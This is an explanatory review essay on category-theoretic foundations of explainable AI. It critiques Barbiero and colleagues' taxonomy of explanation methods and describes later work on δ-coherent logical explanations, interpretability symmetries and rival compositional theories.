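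LIME is listed as both a post-hoc and a model-agnostic method, which is the usual view of it. Under the definitions, though, a post-hoc explainer takes the parameters 𝒫 as input and a model-agnostic one doesn't. LIME can be given the post-hoc type by having it take 𝒫 and ignore it, since a Cartesian category always allows discarding. But every model-agnostic method can then be given the model-specific type in the same way, so the types no longer separate the two kinds, which differ only in whether the function's output depends on 𝒫. A sound version of the taxonomy would probably define each kind by the least access a method needs.

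The type 𝒴 × 𝒳 also doesn't quite describe what LIME needs, because LIME has to query the model on samples it generates. Somebody with only a log of past inputs and outputs has data of this type at every moment but can't query the model on new inputs. For an auditor, the difference between having a log and being able to query the model is as important as access to parameters, but the taxonomy doesn't include it.

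RISE is misplaced for a related reason. It is classed as forward-based, a type that includes the model's parameters, but it needs only the model's scores for masked images. Concept embedding models, a later relative of concept bottleneck models, are listed as post-hoc methods although they learn their concepts and their task together. This slip is odd because Barbiero and Giannini helped introduce concept embedding models.

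The forward and backward kinds have two further problems. The appendix table puts the parameters in the backward row and the gradient in the forward row, the reverse of the main text, so the rows appear to have been swapped. More seriously, the main text uses the wrong gradient, that of the loss with respect to the parameters. A basic saliency map uses the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input, and Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the output with respect to values in an inner layer. For the two-weight classifier and the input (1, 0), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (0.731, 0), which singles out the first feature. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is about (0.197, 0.197), so a saliency map would mark the two features equally.

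All of these faults can be fixed, and none is a reason to avoid sorting methods by access. But Barbiero and colleagues present rigour as their taxonomy's advantage over informal ones, and a reader who took the printed types literally would misclassify several of the best-known methods.

### Grad-CAM, LIME and equal expressive power

Barbiero and colleagues think researchers overlook the difference between syntactic and semantic explanations more than any other aspect of explanations. They hold that most existing methods are semantic, and use Grad-CAM and LIME to show how the distinction is useful.

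For Grad-CAM, they take a small fragment of first-order logic, the logic of objects and their properties. The vocabulary has one constant for each pixel, p₁, p₂ and so on, and one predicate S, meaning "is salient". The syntactic explanation joins together a statement for every salient pixel, for example

S(p₁) ∧ S(p₂).

The heat map is the corresponding semantic explanation, because it gives the symbols concrete values. LIME's vocabulary has a constant for each feature, such as *beak* or *wing*, and a predicate R for "is relevant". Its syntactic explanation might be R(*beak*) ∧ R(*yellow*), and its semantic explanation is the bar chart.

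If there are as many pixels as features, one can rename S as R and each pixel as a different feature. The authors conclude that the two forms of explanation have the same syntactic expressive power, so anyone can convert a saliency map into a feature-importance explanation, or the reverse, without loss of meaning or truth. They also argue that comparing the expressive power of explanations requires comparing their vocabularies and syntax. User studies that compare visualisations measure how well people understand the display, not the expressive power of the explanation.

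The part about syntax is correct. When the two vocabularies are the same size and the renaming is one-to-one, the languages differ only in notation, and the satisfaction condition guarantees that the renaming preserves truth. But Barbiero and colleagues generalise too far when they say the result holds for any map between the vocabularies that preserves arity, the number of arguments each predicate takes. A map that sends every pixel to *beak* preserves arity but loses information, just as merging *flies* and *animal* did. The renaming has to be one-to-one and leave no feature out, and in practice the vocabularies are seldom the same size. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, while LIME typically divides an image into a few dozen patches.

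Even a perfect renaming need not preserve meaning in the ordinary sense. Three pixels can be matched one-to-one with three features in six ways, and all six satisfy the satisfaction condition, including those that don't match a pixel on the bird's beak to the word *beak*. A bar chart made from a heat map in this way could therefore label a patch of sky *wing*. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires a sound translation to keep sentences true of the same objects. By that standard, "black" can be translated as "noir" but not as "un", although both are acceptable as renamings.

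Two methods can also have equal expressive power and still disagree. For the same picture and the same classifier, Grad-CAM might highlight a cat's ears while LIME highlights the carpet. To decide which method to trust, we need to know which is right about the classifier, and we can't learn that by comparing their expressive power.

The syntactic form also loses degrees of salience. Suppose one heat map gives three pixels the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. If every value above 0.4 counts as salient, both maps become S(p₁) ∧ S(p₂), although the most important pixel differs between them. In first-order logic S(p₁) is either true or false, so a heat map with graded values is not a model of the vocabulary that the paper gives it. A logic with truth values between 0 and 1 could accommodate Grad-CAM, but LIME would need more, since its weights are negative when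 a feature counts against the answer.

The advice about user studies is only partly right. If two displays present the same numbers and people do better with one of them, the difference comes from the display. But a study that compares Grad-CAM with LIME varies both the content and the display, so its results may reflect either. Tests of displays should therefore hold the content fixed. Treating human understanding as a side issue would be a mistake, because the field's purpose is to make models understandable to people.

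### The case for symbolic explanations

Barbiero and colleagues also argue that semantic explanations have limits. A heat map is tied to one image, which may stimulate the imagination, but they think this often makes the explanation narrower and less robust, and hinders understanding in the long run. They prefer symbolic languages, such as first-order logic or natural language, and recommend research on accurately "lifting" semantic explanations into them.

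This preference does not follow from the framework, since institution theory treats sentences and models as counterparts and doesn't rank them. The authors support it by citing other works, including Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and a 2019 paper in which Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that tiny changes to an image can greatly alter its saliency map without changing the classifier's answer. That is a weakness of saliency maps, but a sentence listing the salient pixels would change along with the map, so expressing the map as a logical sentence wouldn't make it more robust.

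A better argument for symbols is that a rule can cover many cases. "If it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane" applies to objects that nobody has photographed yet. But the paper's own syntactic version of Grad-CAM lacks this advantage because it isn't a general rule. If a tenth of the pixels in that photograph are salient, the sentence joins about 5,000 statements of the form S(p), all about a single image, and most people would rather have the heat map.

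Logical form does not guarantee that an explanation is accurate. Fioravanti and colleagues reported that their later method significantly reduced contradictory and unfaithful explanations on two synthetic benchmarks, which implies that the logic-based explanations they compared it with had both faults. The value of the recommendation to lift explanations accurately therefore depends mainly on whether the lifting is accurate, and the 2023 definitions provide no way to test this.

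## How did other researchers respond, and what did the authors do next?

Few researchers outside the team have taken up the framework. The 2024 chapter had four citations in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, according to a record indexed in February 2026. That count excludes citations in preprints, so it somewhat understates the attention. Even the most closely related work contains little or nothing about the framework, and no public review or detailed outside critique of its definitions seems to exist. The most direct criticism comes from a later paper by two of the original authors and five new colleagues.

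### A passing mention and a rival theory

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) discuss the 2023 paper in one sentence of *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*. The five authors, all at the quantum computing company Quantinuum, cite its first version as an application of lenses to models that produce "explanations" for their outputs. They don't comment on the definitions, but their quotation marks probably express doubt, since they also put them around the outputs of post-hoc methods they distrust. The description fits the 2023 paper's later version badly, because its authors chose streams over lenses.

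Tull and colleagues' own theory starts from similar mathematics. A *compositional model* consists of a free category of diagrams and a functor that makes its wires and boxes concrete, the same pattern as XLearn and its translators. But XLearn puts every network inside one box, while Tull and colleagues draw different diagrams for different kinds of model, so a decision tree looks different from a transformer and readers can see which parts feed into which. Their theory leaves out the training process, which takes up most of XLearn.

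An *interpretation* then connects the diagram to "human-friendly" terms. One part names wires and boxes, and the other names particular values. In an image model, for example, a wire might stand for brightness, with 0 meaning "dark" and 1 meaning "bright". The two parts must agree, though either may leave some components unnamed.

If enough parts of a diagram are named, an explanation can be an argument about the diagram. In one of the paper's toy examples, a model represents a yellow banana and outputs "tasty". By one equation, a yellow banana is also sweet, and by another, sweetness is enough for tastiness. Rewriting the diagram with these equations proves that the output must be "tasty". The equations have to hold in the model, at least approximately, whereas under the 2023 definitions a program could print the same two statements without using either of them.

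This idea of explanation is much stricter and covers far fewer systems. The inner parts of a transformer usually have no known meaning, so there is little to rewrite. Tull and colleagues leave open how a system could learn a meaningful structure from data. They also say little about people, because the theory takes the list of human-friendly terms as given.

Later researchers could choose between the two theories. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Quantinuum theory and cites neither the 2023 paper nor the 2024 chapter. *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning* (Jia, Peng and colleagues, 2024) surveys categorical work on machine learning, including the accounts of gradient-based learning that Barbiero's framework resembles. Its 159 references include neither version of the paper, though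 they do include a different categorical paper on explainable AI from 2023.

### An explanation that has to match the model

The 2025 sequel by Fioravanti and colleagues addresses the most serious gap in the 2023 definition of an explanation, which is that it does not require fidelity. The sequel groups the 2024 chapter with works that "focus on backpropagation and gradient-based learning" and presents explainability as the sequel's own purpose. That is an odd way to describe a foundation for explainable AI, but not an unfair one, because so much of the 2023 mathematics concerns the learner.

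The problem they study arises when a method turns a network's continuous scores into yes-or-no rules. Their example is f(x, y) = min(1, x + y), a version of "or" from fuzzy logic, where truth values range from 0 to 1. A classifier answers yes when f is at least 0.5. An explainer rounds each input to 1 if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, then reports the result as a rule.

| Input | f | Class | Rounded input | Explanation |
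|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | no | (0, 0) | ¬x ∧ ¬y |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | yes | (0, 0) | ¬x ∧ ¬y |

The explainer gives "x and y are both low" as the reason for a no and also as the reason for a yes.

To exclude such cases, Fioravanti and colleagues write δ for the rounding and call a function *δ-coherent* at an input x if

δ(f(x)) = δ(f(δ(x))).

In words, rounding the input first must not change the class. The fuzzy "or" is coherent at (0.2, 0.2), because f(0, 0) = 0 also means "no", but it is not coherent at (0.2, 0.4). A function is δ-coherent if it meets the condition at every input. The minimum, min(x, y), is δ-coherent because it is at least 0.5 exactly when both inputs are.

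The *explaining functor* F_δ turns each coherent function into a Boolean function, one whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. It restricts the inputs to 0s and 1s and rounds the output, which gives a truth table that can be written as a formula. For example, min(x, y) becomes x ∧ y. Coherence guarantees that the formula gives the right class for every input, including those between 0 and 1. The 2023 definition lacked this link to the model's behaviour. The sentence "p or not p" can now explain only a classifier that always answers yes.

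The fidelity concerns answers, not mechanisms. Two networks that always agree on the class get the same formula, however differently they work inside.

### Composition and its limits

Because F_δ is a functor, it preserves composition, so one can explain a chain of coherent functions by explaining each function and substituting the formulas. For instance, the formula for max(min(x, y), z) is (x ∧ y) ∨ z. This matters for concept bottleneck models, which chain a concept predictor and a task predictor.

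Without coherence, correct-looking explanations of the parts can add up to a wrong explanation of the whole. In an example from the paper, f returns 0.2 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for all others, while g returns 0 for an input of exactly 0 and 1 for anything larger. After rounding, each function seems to return its input unchanged, so the combined explanation is that the output is 1 only if the input is high. But g returns 1 for an input of 0.2, so the two functions chained together always return 1.

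Suppose a repair method Γ makes every function coherent and leaves already coherent functions unchanged. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that no such method preserves composition, so repairing functions and then composing them can give a different result from repairing their composition. The main idea of the proof is to take an incoherent function g, whose repaired version Γ(g) must differ from g at some input a. Let f be the function that always returns a. Constant functions are coherent, so Γ leaves f unchanged. The composition f ; g always returns g(a), so Γ leaves it unchanged too. But composing the repaired functions gives Γ(g)(a), which differs from g(a).

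They avoid this problem by treating functions with the same repaired version as equal and composing only the repaired versions. This gives a functor defined for every function, but the guarantee is limited because the new composite can differ from the network someone actually runs. In the example just given, the composite returns Γ(g)(a), while the network returns g(a).

The paper's two specific repairs have a further problem, found by a hand check rather than in a published objection. Theorem 3 adds an input c and extends f to a function that equals f wherever f is coherent and c everywhere else. For the fuzzy "or" with input (0.2, 0.4) and c = 1, the extended function gives 1. Rounding turns the input into (0, 0, 1), where f is coherent, so the extended function gives f(0, 0) = 0. Because rounding the input changes the class, the extended function is not coherent. Theorem 4 replaces incoherent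 outputs with those of some coherent function, and it fails at the same point if that function always returns 1.

Both errors seem to come from an earlier remark that a function coherent at one input is coherent at every input with the same rounded form. The table above contains a counterexample. The repair works if one groups inputs by their rounded form and uses c for the whole group whenever f is incoherent anywhere in it. But the extended function then disagrees with f at (0.2, 0.2), contrary to Theorem 3. If one keeps the agreement that Theorem 3 states, c can never affect the class. The functor for coherent functions and the result about composition do not depend on this mistake.

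### Two small experiments

Fioravanti and colleagues tested the idea with Logic Explained Networks, neural networks that output logical formulas with their predictions. One network learned exclusive or (XOR), which is coherent by design and true when exactly one of two inputs is high, and the other learned the fuzzy "or". Each had 1,000 training points and 250 validation points, drawn uniformly from the unit square, and 1,000 test points concentrated in the difficult regions. For the fuzzy "or", the team also tried adding a feature, nc, that marks incoherent samples.

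| Task | Class explained | Formula | Accuracy of formula on test points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | no | (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬y) | 94.8% |
| XOR | yes | (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (y ∧ ¬x) | 94.8% |
| Fuzzy "or" | no | ¬y | 67.1% |
| Fuzzy "or" | yes | x ∨ ¬x | 75.7% |
| Fuzzy "or" with nc | no | ¬x ∧ ¬nc | 83.8% |
| Fuzzy "or" with nc | yes | x ∨ nc | 83.8% |

For the fuzzy "or", the network classified 88.4% of the test points correctly, but its explanation for "yes" was "x or not x". So an existing explanation method produced the empty sentence that the 2023 definition allows.

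The improvement to 83.8% is less impressive than it looks, because identifying a sample as incoherent requires knowing the model's answer for it. When both inputs are low, the fuzzy "or" is incoherent exactly where the answer is yes. The explanation "yes, because x is high or the sample is incoherent" therefore partly repeats the answer it is meant to explain. With the incoherence feature nc available, x ∨ y ∨ nc would describe the target function perfectly, so the method did not find the best formula.

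The paper's figure of 98.5% coherence on the training data is also puzzling. In a uniform sample, about an eighth of the points should fall where the fuzzy "or" is incoherent, so an accurate network should be coherent on roughly 87.5% of them. Perhaps the authors measured coherence in some other way. The experiments illustrate the problem well but give little evidence about explanations of larger models or real data.

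### Four symmetries and a human user

In January 2026 Barbiero and colleagues questioned the foundations more broadly in a paper later accepted at a workshop of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Of its seven authors, only Pietro Barbiero and Francesco Giannini also co-wrote the 2023 paper. The seven authors name the 2024 chapter as an inspiration, but they also list it, with the Quantinuum theory and Miller's review, among foundational works that offer neither a formal way to verify interpretability nor principles for designing interpretable models. The criticism is fair, since the 2023 definitions let one check little more than the form of an explanation.

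The new paper defines "interpretable model" instead of "explanation". Its definition requires four *symmetries*, meaning transformations that preserve some structure, and the authors hypothesise that these are enough.

*Inference equivariance* requires that the user can predict what the model will do. Let τ_X translate the model's inputs into the user's terms, let τ_Y translate its outputs, and let h be the user's mental model. Then

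model ; τ_Y = τ_X ; h.

Running the model and translating its answer must give the same result as translating the input and letting the user predict. Checking this case by case is hopeless for most inputs. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions. (The paper compares the number of evaluations with the atoms in the observable universe, which is a large overstatement, but the point stands.)

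*Information invariance* makes the check smaller by requiring that the model can work from a much simpler summary Z of the input X without losing anything relevant to its answer Y. Formally, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that X provides no further information about Y once you know Z.

*Concept-closure invariance* restricts the translations. Without it, one could translate every output as "an animal", and the user's predictions would always be right. The paper defines a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The objects are all those that satisfy every sentence, and the sentences are all those true of every object. Sound translations, such as "black" to "noir", preserve this pairing. The definition reuses the sentences and models of the 2023 theory, where an explanation could consist of either one alone, but requires each to fit the other.

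*Structural invariance* requires the model to belong to a class that the user can reason about. The paper illustrates this with two users and a probabilistic version of XOR. A student can think only in terms of adding up separate weights. If each input alone raises the score, then both together must raise it further, so the student cannot represent XOR. A researcher can represent it by also imagining a correction when both inputs are present. The same model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

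This brings back the human recipient whom the 2023 paper had dropped from Palacio and colleagues' definition. It also makes the theory depend on facts about people that it does not supply, because Barbiero and colleagues take the user's class of mental models as given. Someone testing a hospital's diagnostic model would first have to use psychology to find out what kinds of reasoning its doctors can follow.

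### The case against feature attribution

The symmetries exclude some methods that the 2023 framework was meant to cover. LIME and other feature-attribution methods score the original inputs, such as pixels or words. Barbiero and colleagues object that these methods don't guarantee a smaller summary containing all and only the relevant information, so the user still has too many cases to consider.

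The objection works well for images but less well for small tables. A loan model with five yes-or-no inputs has only 32 possible cases, which a patient user could check without a summary. A method that does not guarantee a good summary may also still help somebody find one, so the argument shows that feature attribution is not enough to make a model interpretable, but not that it is useless.

Gauderis and colleagues responded within months. They agree that the symmetries can guide the design of interpretable models, but consider them hard to apply to an already trained black box, which may not satisfy them. They instead propose a sliding scale that favours the shortest explanation detailed enough to reconstruct what a component does within a chosen margin of error. This reconstruction test excludes valid but trivial descriptions of a component, such as "a mathematical function". In their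 toy classifier of animals and colours, describing one undivided box takes 2,096 bits, while describing a version with separate paths for animals and colours takes 1,744.

This seems more practical for existing networks, though it has a similar difficulty with people. It is easy to compute the length of a description in bits, but not how hard it is for a person to understand.

### Two objections and the replies

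Barbiero and colleagues also answer the view that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will, because what counts as interpretable depends on the user and the task. They point out that three of the four symmetries refer explicitly to a human user, so the same definition can give different results for different people, as it does for the student and the researcher. This is a good answer, but it does not show that these four conditions are the right ones, and the authors allow that future work may add others.

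A more practical objection is that the mathematics is unfamiliar to most people who work on interpretability. The 2023 paper asked readers to accept the abstraction for the sake of a comprehensive theory. The 2026 paper concedes that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, gives simple examples for its symmetries, and puts its main ideas in highlighted boxes that take under three minutes to read. This should help people understand the proposal, but to apply it they would still have to write down the translations and the user's class of mental models, and the paper gives no procedure for either.
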